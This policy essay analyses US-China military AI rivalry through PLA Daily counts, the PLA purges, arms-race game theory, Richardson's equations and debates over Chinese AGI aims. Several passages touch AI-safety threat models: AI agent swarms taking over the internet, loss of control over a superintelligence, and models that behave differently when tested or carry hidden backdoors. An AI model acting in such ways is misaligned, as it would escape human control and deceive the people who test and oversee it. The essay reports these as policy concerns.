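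In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) found that the number of articles affirming the human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The table compares this with other subjects in the same newspaper. The yearly rates are averages calculated from Lim's totals.

| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Increase | Average growth a year |
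|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times | 15% |
| Affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times | 19% |
| Link AI to training data or data quality | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times | 36% |

Articles making the promise therefore increased somewhat faster than AI articles overall, rising from about 4.7 per cent of them in 2018 to 6.1 per cent in 2025. But articles that discussed AI together with command, where the promise would naturally come up, also roughly tripled. If the promise had only kept pace with them, it would have appeared in about 135 articles in 2025 instead of 153. Most of the rise came from the newspaper's growing interest in AI and command, and only a little from greater insistence on human authority. Despite the raw growth, the figures show only that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the promise.

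Lim searched the full text of every article for Chinese terms about AI, command and party control, then identified themes using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming human authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it. Because nobody sorted the articles by hand, others can repeat the method exactly. But an article that affirms human authority once counts as much as one devoted to the subject, and a passage describing a foreign army's rules might also match. Lim therefore treats the totals as a record of how often the newspaper uses certain phrasing.

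Everything in *PLA Daily* requires official authorization, so the counts show which position the institution was willing to repeat for eight years, but they cannot show what officers believe.

The PLA could have been following America in making these promises, since the American directive had required human judgment since 2012. The newspaper also distinguishes between a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, terms that were already common in English-language debates about autonomous weapons. But using these terms does not mean the PLA copied American policy. The newspaper's reason for human control is that only a commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war, and Lim did not test for American influence. Lim's yearly counts also stop in 2025, just before Hegseth's memorandum. If the American turn to speed spreads to China, these promises should become less frequent or more weakly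 worded from 2026 onwards.

### Party control and the purge

Lim looks for an explanation inside China. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field, was the only one left of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

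Lim thinks the purge and the enthusiasm for AI both arise because Xi does not fully trust his officers. In this view, Xi removes many of them and hopes that machines will make up for the loss. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* supports Lim's explanation of the purge. It concludes that Xi wants a PLA absolutely subordinate to the party and that his effort to create one is likely to harm its readiness for several years.

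The second half fits the PLA's requests for software to compensate for weak officers, but *PLA Daily* gives it almost no support. The newspaper insists that machines cannot replace experienced commanders, even though Xi is removing them while buying machines.

The purge explains the demand for AI better than it explains the promises about human authority, which date from the first years of the AI boom, long before Zhang's fall. Concern for party control is a more likely source of those promises, but Lim's evidence fits this explanation poorly. Articles defending human command on operational grounds, such as the needs of the battlefield, outnumbered those defending it on grounds of party control by well over 20 to one.

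Lim replies that the professional and the political cannot be separated in the PLA, and that a professional argument can serve a political purpose. That may be true, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because both professional and political language would then support it.

The purge could also make military software less reliable. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may report that their units are ready when they are not, as KGB officers once sent Moscow warnings they did not believe. A program that relies on readiness reports or supply records would learn from the false ones. Programs that recognize ships in satellite images would be affected much less, because they rely on sensors.

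*PLA Daily* often discusses bad data. It mentioned fabricated data 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six times in all of 2025. But Lim found no article that connected fear of the purge with the data that military AI depends on. Chinese officers may not have noticed the connection, or may know they cannot print it.

All this weakens the case that China is imitating the United States. If Xi wants AI because he distrusts his officers, he has a reason to hurry regardless of what Hegseth writes. The party also has a reason to keep requiring human control after Washington relaxes its version of the rule, if the requirement is meant to protect the party's own control. American haste could still affect how much China spends and which systems it buys first, but it would add to motives China already has.

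### Why restraint is harder to export

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He also called a Chinese lead in AI gravely dangerous and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

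Beijing rejected the essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

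The Chinese case can rest on Amodei's openly stated wish to keep America's edge. If both countries slow down while only one can buy the best chips, the country that is behind will probably stay behind. The essay also appeared a few days after American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said Washington wanted a monopoly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if America wants it from China while denying China computing power.

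Americans who deny that such calls are about containment can point to the rest of the essay. A global slowdown would also bind American companies, including Amodei's own, which would be unnecessary if the aim were only to hold China back. Amodei also wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". On this view, the chip controls make a slowdown possible, because Americans will not agree to pause if that gives the lead to an authoritarian rival. Amodei was also not speaking for his government. The Pentagon had spent part of the year trying to force his company to drop its limits, and Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down calls for a slowdown the day after the essay appeared.

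Both sides have a point, because the essay asked everyone to slow down but also asked China to accept second place while they did. Beijing's answer therefore shows only that it rejects restraint on those terms. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had himself recently called for a faster start on a system to manage AI's risks. The essay was mainly about AI in general, so the reply is only indirect evidence of what China would accept for weapons.

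Trump and Xi discussed AI later that month. After the state visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the discussion had been in depth and the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Asked why the American account of the visit called the technology "super intelligence", the spokesperson said China was happy to respect the choice of term. The published remarks include nothing about limits on military AI.

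Restraint is at a disadvantage to haste at every step of the argument that American rules spread to rivals. Haste is easy to see because it produces new organizations and contracts, whereas nobody in Beijing can observe a weapon that the Pentagon decided not to build. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command only two months after Hegseth proposed it.

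Restraint also has fewer paid advocates, since companies profit from selling drones but hardly anyone profits from longer reviews. A government also risks more by copying restraint that its rival is secretly ignoring, which could lose it a war, than by mistakenly copying a rival's haste, which wastes money. The 2024 nuclear statement avoided these problems largely because each leader wanted humans to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, regardless of what the other did.

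### Russia needed no example

Russia opposed new rules on autonomous weapons well before Washington began prioritising speed in military AI. In December 2023 it was one of four states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about such weapons. The United States voted in favour and China abstained. Russian diplomats have long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

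By September 2026, American and Russian lawyers were deleting the same clauses at UN talks in Geneva. The Washington Post described the last day of one round, relying on documents and three people familiar with the matter. According to Tan Jingjing's account of that report for Xinhua, both delegations pushed to remove requirements that AI weapons behave predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review AI-chosen targets before a strike. Each delegation brought about ten lawyers, who made changes faster than smaller delegations could follow. UN cameras were off, and outside observers had left the room.

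The 2023 American directive contains provisions similar to some of those the diplomats cut. They may have known that a looser directive was coming, or they may have been content to follow such rules at home without being obliged to other countries to do so. Xinhua had its own reasons to carry a story that embarrassed both countries, and its account does not mention what the Chinese delegation did. But if the Post's report is right, Washington has moved towards Moscow's position, the opposite of what should happen if American rules spread to rivals.

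Russia's strongest reasons for more autonomy come from the war in Ukraine. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that has to wait for approval may then be lost. About two years ago, ten autonomous Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area. Russian commanders who face such weapons have reason to want their own, whatever the American rules are.

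## How fear on each side feeds fear on the other

A Russian commander who buys autonomous drones because Ukraine has them gives Ukraine a reason to buy better ones. This can happen even between countries that would both rather not compete. The political scientist John Herz called this problem the security dilemma in a 1950 article, *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. No world government protects states from one another, so each must arm for its own safety, and its neighbours cannot be sure what the arms are for.

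In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis thought this problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Fortifications protect a country without threatening anyone, but missiles that are useful only if fired first threaten everyone in range. Military AI is hard to classify as defensive or offensive because much of the software serves both purposes and a satellite photograph cannot show what software a missile carries. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng feared in *PLA Daily* that AGI would, but cheap drones in Ukraine have also helped defenders stop tanks.

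The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, found a similar problem among ordinary people when he travelled around the Soviet Union in 1960 talking to people he met. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he reported that Soviets and Americans each thought the other's government was the aggressor, deceived its own population and could not be trusted. Someone who believes this can dismiss a friendly act as a trick and treat a hostile one as proof, so experience does little to correct the belief.

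Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, described an "action-reaction phenomenon" between American and Soviet weapons programmes in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. In 1961 his department did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, so it planned for a large number. The Soviet Union at first built fewer, which left the United States with more weapons than it had intended, and Moscow then reacted to those weapons. In the same speech McNamara announced a limited missile defence, aimed mainly at China.

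### When the other side wants more than safety

These accounts assume that both sides mainly want to be safe. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Randall Schweller objected that if every state wanted only safety, none would have much to fear. Some states arm because they want territory or influence, and a rival's restraint gives them an opportunity. The usual example is Germany in the 1930s, when British and French concessions did not satisfy Hitler.

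The two views lead to opposite advice. Threats make a frightened rival more dangerous, while reassurance may calm it. But reassurance encourages an ambitious rival, which only strength will stop. Harold Brown, another American defence secretary, thought the Soviet record supported the tougher view, and told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". But a Soviet arms industry that kept its factories busy whatever the Americans did would have produced the same pattern without any plan of conquest.

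China's aims are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. It wants to bring Taiwan under its control, which would mean changing the status quo by force if the island refused, but Chinese leaders regard this as defending their own territory. Beijing therefore sees a Chinese missile that can sink an American carrier near Taiwan as defensive, while Taipei sees it as offensive, and more information about the missile would not settle the disagreement.

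### A game of racing and holding back

A simple game shows how much each side's choice can depend on what it expects the other to do. Suppose the United States and China must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for a new military use of AI or hold back. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| | China holds back | China races |
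|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 for each | United States 1, China 3 |
| **United States races** | United States 3, China 1 | 2 for each |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint, because a race costs money and is dangerous even for the winner, but each would rather race than hold back alone. Suppose the United States values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2 and holding back alone at 1. If it thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, the expected value of holding back is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and that of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is one half, so American planners should hold back if they think China is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

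If a country that falls behind can never catch up, as Hu Xiaofeng feared in 2016, holding back alone might be worth −2 instead of 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. Each country then needs much more confidence that the other will hold back before it does so itself, even though neither has become more aggressive or likes racing any better.

The threshold depends on how much a side loses by holding back instead of racing when the other side races, and how much it gains by holding back instead of racing when the other side holds back. It equals the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 in the original game and 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 when falling behind is permanent.

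An ambitious state would value racing alone more than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 5 to China, for example, it would race whatever it expected the Americans to do. Suspicion of such ambition can cause a race even when it is mistaken. Suppose neither country is ambitious in this way, but each thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other is. Each can then be at most 75 per cent confident of the other's restraint. That is enough if a country needs 50 per cent confidence to hold back, but if it needs 80 per cent, both would race even though both prefer mutual restraint.

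Unlike the players in the game, real governments choose repeatedly, learn from earlier choices, and can hold back in one area while racing in another. Their officials also disagree about the payoffs.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, described arms races as a gradual process. In his model, three things change a country's level of arms. It rises in reaction to the rival's level, falls because weapons are expensive, and rises because of grievances that would exist even if the rival had no weapons. For two countries with arms levels *x* and *y*, the equations are:

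change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *a* is how strongly cost restrains it, and *g* is its grievance. If *k* is 0.8 and *a* and *g* are both 1 for each country, both countries' arms settle at a level of 5. At that level, the rival's arms push each country up by 4 and grievance pushes it up by 1, while cost pulls it down by 5.

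But a country reacts to what it thinks its rival has. If each overestimates the other by 20 per cent, the effective reaction rises from 0.8 to 0.96, and the level at which they settle becomes five times as high.

| Each side's error about the other | Level at which both settle |
|---|---|
| Underestimates by 20% | 2.8 |
| No error | 5 |
| Overestimates by 10% | 8.3 |
| Overestimates by 20% | 25 |
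| Overestimates by 25% | None: both keep growing |

With a 25 per cent error on both sides, the reaction exactly cancels the restraint, and the grievance keeps pushing both sides up indefinitely. These numbers are also illustrative. The error has such a large effect because the reaction was already close to the restraint. With a reaction of 0.4, the same error would raise the settling level only from about 1.7 to 2.

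One side's error also affects the other. If only the first country overestimates by 20 per cent, it settles at about 8.4 and its rival at 7.8. The rival has made no mistake, but it reacts to the extra weapons the first country has built. An intelligence analyst who compared the two arsenals would see two heavily armed countries and might not guess that the build-up began with a bad estimate.

The evidence for such models is mixed. Richardson compared the military spending of France and Russia with that of Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913 and found an excellent fit, but he had only four yearly changes. Later researchers studying American and Soviet budgets often found that a country's own budget from the previous year predicted its spending better than its rival's budget did. Some have found a clearer reaction between India and Pakistan. Spending by two growing economies can also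 rise together without either reacting to the other.

Nobody can yet seriously test the equations on military AI, because there are no reliable figures for spending on it. But they still show that modest errors can have large effects, so it is worth asking how well Americans judge China.

### American beliefs about Chinese AI

Many prominent Americans have said that China was winning the AI race, even while Chinese authors were complaining that China was behind. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* lists examples. American executives at Davos gave this warning in 2019. In 2021 the Pentagon's former software chief said China had already won, while three Chinese authors described the development of AI in China's military training as "relatively weak". Other Americans disagreed, and in 2022 two of them published an article called "No, China is not winning the AI race".

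The software chief meant AI in general, including civilian technology, while the Chinese authors were writing about their armed forces, so China could have been strong in AI overall but weak in its military use. Zeng argues that the American claims still helped persuade the Biden administration to cut off China's supply of advanced chips, and thereby sped up the race. American officials also gave more specific reasons for the controls, such as China's work on weapons of mass destruction, so it is hard to say how much the claims contributed.

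The boldest American proposal was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the project that built the first atomic bombs. It came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report every year on the security effects of trade with China. *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024) announced on 19 November 2024 that the commissioners had unanimously approved that year's report, which put the program at the top of its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the commission wanted the Pentagon to help make the project a priority.

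Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The few mentions of AGI were all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Lovely also found basic technical mistakes. The commissioners called OpenAI a model, when it is a company. They also defined AGI both as matching people and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which would make it hard to know when such a project had succeeded.

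Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials said the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four, while the United States had dozens. The comparison is a fair warning, but it does not show that the commission was wrong about China, and Lovely did not claim it was.

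Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, made a more careful case to Axios (2025). He said that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. His argument holds even if China has no crash programme, as long as there is a fair chance that it will start one and whoever finishes first gains a large advantage. In the game above, this corresponds to a low estimate of China's restraint and a heavy loss from falling behind.

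Chinese state media covered the commission's report without sounding frightened. Xu and Yang (2024), in *US report on China slammed*, quoted experts who thought the report made Washington look weak and defensive. But state media would be unlikely to admit alarm, so their coverage is poor evidence of what Chinese planners thought.

In August 2026 the commission also warned that China was treating data as a national asset, while American companies had used nearly all the training material on the open internet. It thought data from Chinese factories could give China an advantage in software for commercial and military robots. Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026) presented this to Chinese readers as hype from a hawkish body. PLA authors, meanwhile, complain of too little data. The commission and the PLA authors could both be right, because data from a car factory cannot be used to train a program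 to recognise a decoy missile launcher. But an American who reads about China's data and a Chinese officer who reads about America's may each conclude that the other country has the advantage. The commission's annual report, published on 18 November, made 30 recommendations and concentrated on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on another fear. It found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were already in wide use across the American economy, and that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. The report therefore presents China as both a dangerous competitor and a copier that depends on the United States. Both can be true, since a copy can be cheap and good enough to spread. The committee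 also worried that Chinese models might behave differently in ways that ordinary tests would miss, which is nearly the same worry that PLA authors have about hidden backdoors in software.

### One Chinese term, two translations

Americans who want to know whether China is pursuing AGI soon run into the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Because *tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", the phrase can mean either AGI or software that does many different jobs.

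In April 2023, the Politburo promoted *tongyong rengong zhineng* for the first time in an official summary of one of its meetings. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translated the phrase as "general artificial intelligence systems". South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated it as "AGI", which it described as a more powerful version of current technology. An American official who read only the newspaper would have had more reason to worry than one who read only the GovAI paper.

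William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at CSET, see little room for confusion. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that a colleague of Ben Goertzel, who popularised the English term "AGI", coined the Chinese phrase to mean the same thing. Their team has read thousands of Chinese documents and finds that they use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. A CSET review of scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 found a significant body of Chinese research on technologies that might lead to AGI, and concluded that China's stated aim was genuine.

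Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, makes the fullest case that AGI is a goal of the Chinese state. He traces the phrase from the national AI plan of 2017 through a series of local programmes. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with state support, set out to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city of Beijing called for "exploring new paths" toward AGI. In April 2025 Shanghai listed several branches of AGI, including brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson thinks Beijing wants both breakthroughs and wide adoption, so evidence that it cares about adoption does not show that it has given up on AGI.

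Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke take the opposite view in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the country's leaders have not made it a national priority. They see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their account, American companies are racing one another and use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. China's August 2025 action plan supports them, since it set targets for AI adoption (70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030) rather than for AI's intelligence.

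Xi's own words also fit their account better. In April 2025 he led a Politburo session on AI. The official summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), stressed self-reliance and applications. Helen Toner, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, noted that it mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. Johnson reads the same session as tacit support for AGI, because Xi urged the party to seize the advantage in AI as a whole. If his view is supported whether or not the term appears, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

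The English translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* thinks that much of Johnson's evidence fits general-purpose AI better than AGI. This seems right for only some of it. A contest in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 enterprises was presumably about useful products, but an institute that wants to reproduce human cognitive abilities is pursuing something much closer to what Americans mean by AGI. Rong and Hu used the English letters "AGI" in *PLA Daily*, so their meaning is clear. Counting how often the phrase appears won't establish its meaning, which has to be worked out for each document.

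Outside observers may have very little text from which to judge a country's intentions. China's 140-page five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions exploring paths for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* in less than half a sentence. Contributors to the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* disagreed about whether the term meant AGI. One pointed out that a five-year plan guides local officials' promotions and so commits more resources than earlier documents did, which is a good reason to take the sentence seriously whether or not the term means AGI.

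Even a clear statement that China wants AGI would not show that it is close to building it. Chinese company founders are open about wanting AGI, but in January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", a more modest goal than surpassing every human mind. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* reports that the term is also a business slogan and the name of a bar in Shanghai.

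Chinese analysts can make the same mistake in reverse. An article on China-US Focus, a website based in Hong Kong, says that Washington began laying the groundwork for AGI in 2016 with the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. But that report said general AI was at least decades away and that long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy. A Chinese planner who trusted the article would believe that the United States had been racing to build AGI for a decade.

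In the game, these readings change each side's estimate of what the other will do. Suppose American officials think China is 60 per cent likely to hold back, then read a translation that lowers their estimate to 40 per cent. If they hold back only when the estimate is above 50 per cent, they now race. China sees this and has good reason to race as well, which makes the translation look right. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict.

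### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the commission called for its Manhattan Project, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons to race for artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) are also reasons to avoid such a race. For the sake of argument, they accepted the assumptions of the race's supporters that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

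On those assumptions, an American project would terrify China and Russia. It would give the United States a decisive advantage only if it could defeat their nuclear deterrents, so they might attack American data centres or chip factories before it was finished. A project that large would be hard to keep secret. If Chinese spies could steal the model, the American lead would disappear, and if they could not, China would have more reason to attack. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

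Winning would also be dangerous. Losing control of a system able to defeat every military would be catastrophic, and the sudden jump in ability that a decisive advantage requires would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if people kept control, the few who held it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies might use their lead in AI to secure an "eternal 1991". That year, which Americans associate with the end of the Cold War, reminds PLA officers of the shock of the Gulf War.

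Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, a game like the one above in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. They give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 11 per cent likely to do so. Even inspections that are far from perfect could therefore give each side enough confidence to hold back.

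That low threshold assumes that holding back alone is only slightly worse than both sides racing. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. They also give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. A state concerned only with survival would build it. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent confident that China would too. The example leaves out the risks of war and of concentrated power, which would lower the 90 per cent figure, but the gap between 11 and 90 per cent shows how much the conclusion depends on the payoffs.

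Supporters of a race reject the payoffs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance, which makes coming second intolerable. Others who favour this view often add that a comfortable lead would buy time for safety work. Katzke and Futerman answer that such a lead would tempt a rival to attack. Both arguments would be weaker if Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe are right that countries gain military advantage from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through their economies and armed forces over many years. In that case there would be no single moment at which a country wins the race, and rivals would have much less reason to bomb each other's data centres.

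Another objection is that the model assumes both governments mainly want to survive. If one of them wanted dominance, it might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, however much it trusted the other. Even governments that want only to survive may misjudge each other badly, as the KGB did when it treated Soviet weakness as a sign that an attack was coming.

Their case for inspections is stronger. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to check compliance also see military secrets. A superintelligence project would probably need enormous data centres, which are already visible to satellites, so inspecting them would reveal little new. This would be much easier than checking whether an army had lengthened its weapons reviews. But the advantage would shrink if developers learned to spread training across many small sites or train with far less computing power.

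Some Chinese and American experts already share a fear of extreme AI risks. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by experts and officials in both countries. Scientists at Peking University warned that an "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic by default, and Americans told Congress of a possible loss of control. Because the paper searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, it cannot show how common such views are. Still, if the Chinese government shared them, it would have more reason to hold back, and American officials who knew this could be somewhat more confident that it would.

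### What the public thinks in nine countries

If fear of rivals drives military AI, people who distrust the major powers might support it more. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested this in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026, they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The survey did not cover Russia.

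Distrust of the major powers made almost no difference overall to support, which was only 0.02 points lower for each extra point of trust. Believing that AI benefits society mattered far more, at 0.45 points, followed by a general willingness to use military force, at 0.17. People with more confidence in the international order were also slightly more supportive, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

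When each power was considered separately, people in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland who distrusted Russia were slightly more likely to support military AI. Other things being equal, an Italian with the lowest possible trust in Russia would be about 0.3 points more supportive than one with the highest. The equivalent gap for belief in AI's benefits is about 2.7 points. Trust in China had no clear effect in any country, including the United States and Taiwan.

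One result resembles a security dilemma. People who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use more, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may think that if a technology is dangerous, their country must have it. They also offer a simpler explanation, that people who call AI risky may just think it is important. Researchers cannot tell from a single survey which explanation is right.

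The results are a reason to be cautious about explaining public support for military AI by fear alone. They are weaker evidence about the officials and officers who make the decisions, since they know more about rival forces and it is their job to worry about them. Public opinion may matter mostly by leaving them free to act. In every country, average support was fairly high for most uses and lowest for the system that killed without human intervention.

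### A lead to lose and a gap to close

American and Chinese fears are alike in many ways, but they start from different positions. Zeng found that the American accounts are mainly about losing the race, while the Chinese articles are about narrowing the gap. Americans who say China is winning usually mean that the United States is about to lose something it has, while Hu Xiaofeng feared that China might never get it.

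The evidence for this contrast is uneven because Zeng read the Chinese articles systematically but relied on a short list of news stories and commentaries for the American side. Headlines tend to be alarmist, and engineers writing in American military journals might sound more like their Chinese counterparts. The contrast may also have weakened since 2022, when the collection ends. Fu Wanjuan hoped for a Chinese lead, and some Americans now fear depending on Chinese models as well as falling behind them.

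Where the contrast holds, it affects what each side does. A country that is ahead can protect its lead by denying technology to others, as the United States has done with advanced chips. The country behind sees this as an attempt to keep it behind permanently, which is what it already feared. Americans then see Chinese efforts to catch up as an attempt to take the lead.

Unequal positions also make restraint harder to agree on. The game above gave both countries 4 for holding back together, but a freeze would leave the United States ahead and China behind. Suppose the freeze were worth only 2.5 to China, less than the 3 it would get from racing alone. China would then race whatever it expected the United States to do, and the United States, knowing this, would race too. Both would end up with 2, less than either would get from the freeze. To make restraint worthwhile for China, the United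 States would have to offer something more, such as access to better chips, which would reduce the lead it fears losing.
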